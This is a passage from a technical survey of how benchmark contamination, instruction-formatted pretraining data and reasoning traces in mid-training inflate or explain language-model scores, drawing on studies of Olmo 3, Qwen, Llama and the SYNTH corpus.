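Spiesberger and colleagues tabulate what nine model releases disclose about this step. The reported run lengths range from 10 (DeepSeek-R1) to 20 (Claude Opus 4.5), and 13 is the most common. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check for meaning, and it gives no details.

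One MBPP item reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A prompt in Olmo 3's post-training data begins "Given a nested list of integers, write a function" and describes the same task. The longest run of words they share is "write a function", and their solution programs share no long run either, so none of these filters would catch the pair. The MBPP question is only ten words long, so a 13-word filter could match it only through its solution. A longer question can also escape the filter, since changing just the 13th, 26th and 39th words of a 40-word problem leaves no run of 13 intact.

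A shorter window catches more paraphrases. The sentence that gives the cake problem's main rule shares exactly eight words in a row with its reworded version, so s1's eight-word filter would catch it and a ten-word filter would not. But shorter windows also produce more false matches, and with CodeForces even long windows produce them. Many CodeForces problems include the same stock sentence limiting the total size of the input. It has 15 words before the number, so a 13-word filter can match two otherwise unrelated problems.

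Some developers now add a search by meaning. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, describes using both methods to find overlaps and then retesting the models without the affected items. Scores changed by less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks and rose slightly on several. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a cleaned test set still includes every item whose duplicate the search missed.

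### Soft contamination in the Olmo 3 corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues made the largest search of this kind so far. Successive versions of their paper give different figures, and those here are from the latest. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b align:

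cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The team embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, and all of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data. For the two coding benchmarks, they took the 100 closest texts to each test item and used a Google Gemini model to judge which were semantic duplicates. Checks against human labels suggest that the model missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged.

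All of the MBPP items and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. For ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, the team found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and at least 70% of those with grids of 4×4 or larger. They found nothing resembling the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories.

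The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, so they are not evidence that the base model was contaminated. They do matter for interpreting the Instruct model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning.

The coding figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. When the team sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs were different problems with the same algorithm. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases in the same language made up only 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 21.5% of the MBPP pairs. People who train for programming contests routinely learn standard algorithms from other problems, and this isn't considered cheating. But the team searched only a hundredth of the pretraining text, so a full search would probably find more duplicates of every type.

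### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning traces for the MuSR and ZebraLogic training examples. Each benchmark had a control from a similar field: True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its rows for semantic duplicates use the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

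| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Trained half | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
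| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The results differ considerably between benchmarks. Training on exact copies of MBPP items led to something close to pure recall, with a gain of 16.6 points on the trained half and 2.4 points, within the margin of error, on the other half. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and one set that combined three kinds of alteration lowered the score by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in the model's training data.

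On MuSR, training on half the items raised the score by about 21 points on both halves, so the gain was not recall. The gain did not carry over to True Detective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning improvement that extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related tasks. As in LIMO and s1, a modest set of traces from a stronger model produced a large gain. The result also depended on which model wrote the traces. Opus 4.5, the original teacher, scores 91.6% on these mysteries. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the traces instead, Olmo's score reached only about 82%. Olmo probably learned how its teacher handles this kind of puzzle.

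This complicates the decomposition above, which treats g as unaffected by the leak. If duplicates of some items also raise scores on the rest, comparing leaked with unleaked items will understate the inflation.

A further experiment used a more realistic dose of duplicates. In the MBPP search, about 40% of a sample from the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or 4 per 10,000 training texts for each test item. The team mixed 500 MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items, into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. They trained three base models on this set and on a clean version for ten epochs (passes through the data). Olmo-3-7B scored 16.9 points higher on the duplicated items, and 11.4 higher on the others, when trained with the duplicates than when trained on the clean version. The gains were 13.2 and 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B, and 15.3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

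These gains are large, but the contamination level is less realistic than it sounds. It is the duplication rate of a very easy coding benchmark, whose tasks are common across the web, applied to murder mysteries that were entirely absent from the real corpus. As a result, material from one benchmark makes up 5% of the training set. Part of Olmo's advantage on the unduplicated items also comes from the clean run getting worse between the fifth and tenth epochs.

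The evidence that the gains are shallow is also mixed. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval scores by nearly 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in basic Python. Olmo scores near chance on True Detective, so that test could easily miss some transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues also address a more basic objection, that developers may now want training to cover every common task, which would make narrow learning good enough. They reply that developers should then say so, and that filling in between familiar examples may work less well in practice than generalizing to new kinds of problem.

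Soft contamination weakens the origin claim, just as instruction data and reasoning traces do. It also undermines the inference from a benchmark score to general reasoning ability, because a model that has learned a standard algorithm from a hundred textbook exercises has a real but narrow ability.

### Forgetting and dilution

A single copy of a test item probably has little effect on a large model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times. The models' advantage on inserted questions over held-out ones grew with the number of copies and the size of the model, and shrank with the amount of other training text. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a 124-million-parameter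 model, 12 copies produced an 18-point advantage at twice the recommended number of tokens and no detectable advantage at 15 times. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was trained on more than ten times the recommended number.

The effect of early contamination can also fade as training continues. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and then trained on fresh text, even 144 copies made no measurable difference after five more Chinchilla lengths. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) largely replicates this, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at that point. Bordt and colleagues also resumed training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, with four copies of four benchmarks added. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training run.

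Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same kind of dilution in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies was memorized less strongly in a run of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. By that measure, Schaeffer and colleagues used very large doses. In their largest model, the 100 copies of MATH that raised scores made up about 2% of all training tokens, whereas one copy of MATH in a 15-trillion-token corpus would make up about one token in ten million.

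*What Improves During Pretraining?* provides some evidence from ordinary web data too, by comparing models trained on text up to successive dates. ARC, PIQA and MMLU came out at different times. If copies had spread online and models had learned them, models trained on later text should have become more confident of the right answers after each release, but they did not.

These results make it unlikely that a few stray copies explain gains of 30 or 40 points. But the forgetting studies tested their models without fine-tuning them first, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that a gap that had disappeared could partly return after fine-tuning. Popular contest problems are also harder to rule out as an explanation, because forum threads and solution pages scatter copies throughout a corpus. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest overfitting on questions spaced evenly through training, stronger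 even than on those near the end.

Leaks in mid-training have less time to fade. Each training step shrinks the existing weights by a factor of 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ a fixed setting called weight decay. By step T, the direct contribution of an update made at step s has shrunk to

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_T λ)

Bordt and colleagues use this product to estimate that, by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Forgetting was even faster in their experiments. But developers lower γ towards zero late in training, so the last factors are close to 1 and the latest updates hardly decay. Mid-training mixes come late in the run and are small, so a test item in one is seen closer to the end of training and makes up a larger share of the data than it would in the main pretraining corpus.

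## Instruction-formatted text in pretraining

Pretraining can also prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's questions. If the corpus has many requests followed by responses, the model may learn to answer in the expected form, and then it has much less left to learn from a small training set.

### How questions and answers reach a base model

Ordinary web pages supply a lot of instruction-formatted text. Forum threads open with a question and continue with replies, help pages list common questions with their answers, and exam sites print problems above the solutions. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also posted their chatbot conversations online, where web crawlers collect them. Developers who never planned to include instruction data may therefore train on transcripts of another company's assistant unless they filter them out. Microsoft AI, for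 example, tried to filter out AI-generated pages.

Other developers add such text on purpose. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists several that described the practice in technical reports. The first Qwen models, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo all had instruction data in pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. The scale has since grown. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns web documents into instruction-and-answer pairs, about three per document. The pipeline produced corpora of roughly 23 billion and 300 billion tokens, in which each pair has the plain labels "Instruction" and "Answer". A model pretrained on such a corpus is trained to answer requests from the first step.

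Developers can also steer a corpus towards a test by choosing among ordinary documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict those scores for the whole pool, and keeps the highest-ranked documents. Even the top documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so this selection need not leak any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count among the same practices a milder version, in which Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mix scored best on benchmarks.

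### Why a nudge may be enough

A base model continues documents. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may well produce a request for a cake recipe, because requests often come in lists. To follow the instruction, the model has to produce a response at all, and the response has to fit the request. For a request x and a response r, the probability splits into these two parts:

p(r | x) = p(some response | x) × p(r | x, some response)

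If pretraining has already taught the model which response fits which request, the second factor is already high enough and only the first needs to rise. Raising it takes little information, because the change is much the same for every request.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this idea on two older base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They deleted the instructions from LIMA's training set and fine-tuned the models on the responses alone. This "response tuning" shows a model what good responses look like but not how they relate to requests. In other runs, they kept the requests but trained on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. An AI judge then compared each model's answers to general instructions with those of a copy fine-tuned on LIMA in the normal way. The table gives each model's win rate, corrected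 for response length. Equal quality would give 50%.

| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 1,000 GSM8K word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| 571 poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| 374 short Python tasks | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Response tuning closed most of the gap. Many responses begin by restating the request, which could have revealed the relationship between the two, but removing these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged. The team also measured the second factor more directly, by checking how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Instruction tuning did not improve this rate, which was 80.4% for the base Llama and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned one, and 74.5% and 74.3% for the corresponding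 OLMo models.

More surprisingly, a model trained only on word problems answered general questions in ordinary prose, though it often finished with the hash marks and number that end a GSM8K solution. Among the single-task models, the exceptions were those trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training. They wrote a small set of rules by hand and multiplied the base model's probability for each next word w by the probability that the rules assign to it:

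p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The first rule makes an ending more likely as the response grows longer, the second changes the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts, and the third penalizes words that the response has already used. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won with the best single-task training. Dropping any one rule cut this to between 10% and 17%. The answers were not very good, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three they print really helps the user. But the rules contain no information about tiramisu or any other subject a user might ask about.

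For everyday instruction following, this result supports the small-set claim even more strongly than LIMA did. The origin claim depends on what was in the two base models' pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results would be less surprising if the developers had included instruction-tuning data in pretraining. They had no assurance about Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had said publicly that they had not intentionally included any. Since the two models behaved alike, the effect probably doesn't require deliberately added instruction data, though forum threads and stray chatbot transcripts could still have been included by accident. The results were also measured by a judge's preference, which can miss large differences in ability, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, so they don't extend to competition mathematics.

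### Base models that answer without a chat template

A chat template is the set of fixed markers that wrap a user's message and the model's reply. A base model trained mainly on web text should need one, or some worked examples, to recognize that it is supposed to answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using six base models and 500 questions from MATH's training set. They gave each model the bare question and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the output was an attempt at an answer or just a continuation of the text. They then repeated the test with two templates, one from DeepSeek's R1 work that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant that thinks before answering, and Qwen's own, with a request to reason step by step.

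Llama-3.1-8B and both DeepSeek models attempted to answer more questions with the R1 template than without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted the smallest share of questions without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. All three Qwen2.5 models attempted every question without a template.

The Qwen models also scored best that way. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

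| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Base models are traditionally prompted with worked examples, but they scored 13 to 14 points higher, or about 60% in relative terms, when given only the bare question. On MATH-500, the smaller model reached 61.8% with the bare question, whereas Wang and colleagues' one-example training started from 36.0%. The choice of prompt therefore affects how large a gain from reinforcement learning appears.

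Liu and colleagues conjecture that this results from the format of the question-and-answer pairs that Alibaba took from its chat-model data to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math. They suspect that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer, with no markers between them, and trained the model to predict the whole string. A bare question would then match the training format, and adding a template would depart from it. They could not check this because Alibaba has not published the corpus.

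The conjecture is plausible. One of the two DeepSeek models was also specialized in mathematics and still did better with a template, so training on a lot of mathematical text doesn't seem to produce the pattern by itself. But scores can't be used to distinguish pairs that Alibaba added on purpose from web pages that print a problem directly above its solution, because the two could look the same in training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 models' instruction following and self-checking to the extensive use of synthetic data in pretraining, a broader category than such pairs. If either account is right, the Qwen base models had in effect already gone through some supervised fine-tuning.

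### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any way of bringing knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike leaking the answers to particular questions, which everyone agrees developers should prevent. Training on the task gives the model practice at the kind of question being tested, but no test item needs to be in the corpus, so a search for overlapping text would not find it. Like other instruction data, such practice weakens the origin claim. It also distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

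To estimate the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the computing power used in pretraining, c the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

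They correct for this by fine-tuning all 56 models on the same data before comparing them. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on each test, which is not statistically significant, because the extra training greatly improved the older models but had little effect on the newer ones.

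They also reproduced a gap much like the newer models' lead using only older models. Fine-tuning these models on the task data put them 8.6 points ahead of their untuned versions on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. The gap disappeared when both groups received the full correction. The models are out of date, but the method doesn't depend on which models are used.

A further experiment required no fine-tuning. Some benchmarks use a "cloze" format, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models led older ones trained with the same compute by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When the researchers listed the same options with letters and asked for a choice, the leads grew to 12 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU from lettered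 options to cloze cut the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models' lead on lettered questions therefore came mostly from being better at picking a letter rather than from knowing more.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar separation within one model's training. The model became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 steps and at answering multiple-choice questions about facts after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until a late training stage that extended its context length.

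### Can equal practice isolate latent ability?

The correction nearly works for multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions for MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, so they can't have taught the older models much history or chemistry. Those models presumably knew the facts but were unfamiliar with the format, and the cloze results are consistent with this.

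The correction works less well for mathematics. The 600,000 practice problems contain about 200 million tokens and outnumber the problems in LIMO's training set by more than 700 to one. Practice on that scale teaches mathematics as well as formatting, so we can't tell from equal scores whether the older models already had the ability or acquired it during the correction. Raghavendra and colleagues' error counts suggest that they acquired at least some of it, because reasoning errors kept falling long after formatting errors had mostly gone.

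A follow-up from the same group is clear about what the correction measures. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call it "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation. They fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, with up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ:

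τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Base models that predicted text better before fine-tuning also tended to rank higher after it. So potential seems to reflect the general quality of pretraining, and it is useful to know when choosing a model to adapt. But a model that learns quickly from 50,000 examples can score as high as one that had the ability from the start, and the small-set claim is about the difference between them.

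Wang and Heckel's version of the correction uses far less outside information. It starts with reinforcement learning on a single labeled example, much as in Wang and colleagues' work. It then continues on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, rewarding whichever final answer the model gives most often. In the original papers' scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trailed its fine-tuned variants by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after all the models went through the procedure, except for the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, which kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are actually gains in familiarity with the task, but that learning from a strong teacher can produce more lasting gains.

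A correction that uses one labeled example can teach a model very little mathematics, so it tests latent ability better than a correction that uses 600,000 solutions. Its results are also more stable. When Wang and Heckel gave a smaller Qwen model a thousand worked solutions, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the solutions came from. With their own method, the choice of labeled example changed the score by less than one point.

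Correcting a model by rewarding its most frequent answer doesn't address leaked test questions. If the model has memorized some of the test, that answer may be a recalled one, and rewarding it makes recall more reliable. Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, with nearly identical results. That makes overfitting during the correction unlikely, but Alibaba's corpus could have contained both halves. All the models in the main comparison descend from the same Qwen base models, so the comparison can show that they share an ability, but not whether it came from web pages or from the question-and-answer pairs that Alibaba added.

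### A corpus written as questions and answers

Measuring what instruction text contributes requires pretraining otherwise identical models with and without it. *It's All Training*, a September 2026 paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, comes close to this. The team built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that AI models generated mainly from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A typical item has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, and some items are multiple-choice. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The team trained a model of about 600 million parameters on SYNTH, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

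They also trained two models with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of steps as the SYNTH model, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents from the web. The SYNTH model produced valid multiple-choice answers straight away, but neither of these did. The team then fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, roughly 100 million tokens in all. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

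| Pretraining data | Later fine-tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | none | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | none | 41.8 | 22.0 |

The SYNTH model followed instructions without fine-tuning, but the team had written instructions into its pretraining corpus. Someone who knew only that it was a base model might have taken its answers as proof that instruction following arises from pretraining without such data. The same model produced no tool calls (structured requests to outside software), which SYNTH does not cover. It learned to make them only after the team trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens, some of them from tool-calling examples.

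The twins' scores after fine-tuning are harder to interpret. They were close to the 25% or so that guessing gives on the multiple-choice tests, so the twins had learned to answer with a letter but not to choose the right one. The team concludes that SYNTH's advantage goes beyond format. That seems right, but the corpora differ in more than format. SYNTH covers each source passage about a hundred times from different angles, and training on it transfers some of the skill of the larger models that wrote it.

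The twins may also have been too small to benefit. Each used about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations in pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations after 16,000 practice questions, and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. The twins had 40,000 questions, so their pretraining compute was probably just below the level at which practice starts to help. A larger web-trained model might gain much more from the same fine-tuning.

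The last row of the table comes from a run on SYNTH with the reasoning traces removed and the questions and answers kept. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so the model did not need the traces to learn the answer format. Open-ended accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Most of the loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and fell from 42.6% to 33.5%, and NuclearQA, which covers nuclear science and fell from 45% to 35%. On ConflictQA, which tests how a model handles information given in the prompt, the version without traces scored 3.9 points higher. The team ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

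## Reasoning traces and curated data in mid-training

Removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH, the Pleias corpus, lowered the model's score by only a few points. But Pleias tested that model straight after pretraining, whereas the small-data experiments fine-tune a model or train it by reinforcement learning before testing it. Traces seem to matter more once such training begins, and many developers now include them in mid-training to prepare models for it.

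### What developers put into the mix

Olmo 3's published recipe lists each dataset. The table shows the 100-billion-token mid-training mix by type, summed from Ettinger and colleagues' figures.

| Type of data | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | 19.2 |
| Question-and-answer text | 13.9 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 |
| Instruction data | 6.1 |
| Science PDFs | 5.0 |

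The Olmo 3 team labels more than half of the mid-training mix synthetic. The reasoning traces come from models such as OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, and make up about 3.3 million documents. If LIMO's 817 solutions held about four million tokens, Olmo 3 had trained on about 2,000 times as much text of that kind before fine-tuning.

About a tenth of the trace tokens are devoted to what the team calls meta-reasoning. These traces cover seven skills, including backtracking, self-evaluation and managing goals, using tasks such as debugging a program or reconstructing a problem from its answer. The team chose them partly because earlier research had linked such habits in base models to larger gains from reinforcement learning. In a short trial run, adding these traces and some puzzles with program-checked answers raised scores on GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8% and on HumanEval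 from 7.9% to 19.5%, compared with web text alone.

Some of the mathematics data is modeled on the MATH benchmark. For each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set, the team generated 100 similar ones, with Python solutions and conversational discussions. When fine-tuning Olmo 3 improves its MATH-500 score, the model has therefore already been trained on about 750,000 variants of MATH problems.

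The team ran mid-training on an earlier mix with and without both the traces and the instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average on mathematics tests from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved every other category. Some of the gain may come from leaked test items, because the team had not yet removed these from the mix, and Flan, one of the two instruction datasets, turned out to be among the most contaminated sources. In a later comparison on the final mix, removing leaked items lowered scores on several tests. It slightly raised the GSM8K score even though the whole benchmark had leaked, perhaps because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

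Another trial may help explain why some base models answer without a chat template. When the team left chat markers in the instruction data, the base model wrote them into its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0, mainly because the grader could no longer parse the answers. The team therefore joined each request to its response with plain line breaks. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba did something similar for Qwen2.5-Math.

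Other developers use very different amounts:

- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 60 billion tokens of mid-training. Reasoning data takes up roughly two-fifths, and the rest is split equally between ordinary chat and data for coding and agents.
- *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 850 billion tokens of reasoning data in a total of 1,150 billion. The percentages printed with these figures imply something closer to 545 billion, which would still be about 65 times Olmo 3's amount.
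- *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mix made up entirely of public post-training and reasoning datasets, with tags that separate the thinking from the answer.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports 150 billion tokens aimed at mathematics and code, following the approach of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which had introduced a specialized mix late in pretraining.

NVIDIA introduces SFT-style examples even earlier, in pretraining itself. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's Nemotron 3 Nano as an example. One of NVIDIA's datasets for this purpose has 336 billion tokens, more than half of them mathematics.

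Most of the small-data evidence comes from Qwen models, whose training data is less well documented. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites Alibaba's reports on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as examples of training on large-scale synthetic data, but calls the details of Qwen's pretraining opaque. Without an itemized list like Olmo 3's, outsiders can't tell how many reasoning traces, if any, a Qwen base model was trained on.

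### How traces prepare a model for later training

Textbook solutions usually show only the path that worked. Reasoning traces also include wrong turns, checks and corrections, so a model trained on millions of them is likely to produce these steps when given a problem. Later training can then reinforce behavior the model has already learned.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show how little the later training may need to change. They split the probability of a response to a problem x into an opening c and the rest y:

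p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

If good reasoning is already likely after a certain opening c, making it likely on a prompt x only requires raising p(c | x). Researchers tested this by supplying the opening and letting the unmodified base model write the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the opening was a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version that the Olmo team trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

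The team found these openings without using an answer key. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most often. The responses after "Okay" were longer, but length does not explain the gain. Some other openings roughly doubled response length and lowered accuracy, and "Okay" kept its advantage when the team cut all responses to the same number of tokens.

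Reinforcement learning seems to work largely by making the same openings more common. In the team's own runs, it raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens of a response and were similar after that. The base Olmo matched its trained version's accuracy when it continued an opening the trained version had written.

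"Okay" probably has this effect because it opens 83% of the synthetic traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test this, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and repeated mid-training from the same checkpoint. Responses that opened with "Chicken" were correct on 2.4% of MATH-500 problems after training on the original mix and 37.2% after training on the edited one. A similar edit made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step".

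The edit also shows why a reward needs something to select from. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so it can favor an opening only if at least one answer in the group uses it. If the opening has probability p, the chance of that in a group of eight is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.14 this is 70%. In the edited model, the probability of "Okay" after the line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. A training run that sampled two million answers, as the one-example experiment did, would then produce that opening about once at most. Reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to discover it, even though "Okay" still led to good reasoning when the researchers supplied it.

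### Giving Llama the habits of Qwen

An earlier comparison of Qwen and Llama helped start this line of research. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

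The team looked for an explanation in four behaviors: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all of them much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. So the team "primed" Llama by fine-tuning it on 1,000 Countdown traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviors, and repeated the reinforcement learning. When the traces included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's results.

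Traces with wrong answers worked as well as traces with right ones, provided they showed the same behaviors. Empty traces, and traces padded to the usual length with placeholder text, left Llama at 30% to 35%. The benefit of the thousand examples therefore came from the behaviors they taught Llama, not from correct solutions or extra length. Reinforcement learning then strengthened those behaviors where they helped. When the traces showed all four, it increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

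It is unclear whether Qwen learned backtracking and checking from ordinary web pages. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text, and found both behaviors infrequent even there. They then built two small corpora of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the behaviors and one from documents that mostly didn't, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both in the same question, thought and answer layout. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after continued pretraining on the first corpus followed by reinforcement learning, but improved little with the second.

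Since both corpora had the same layout, format alone can't explain the difference. But the team had instructed the rewriting model to include the behaviors in the first corpus, so that corpus was not plain web text and may have passed on some of the model's own habits. It was also only about twice the estimated size of LIMO's fine-tuning set, so the same few million tokens would count as a small training set in one paper and as pretraining data in another.

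Wang, Zhou and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, using mathematics problems. Under reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B tended to begin with a boxed answer and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit, while Qwen2.5-3B wrote gradually longer solutions and improved steadily. The team mid-trained Llama in various ways, for 20 billion tokens each time, and then ran the same reinforcement learning on each resulting model.

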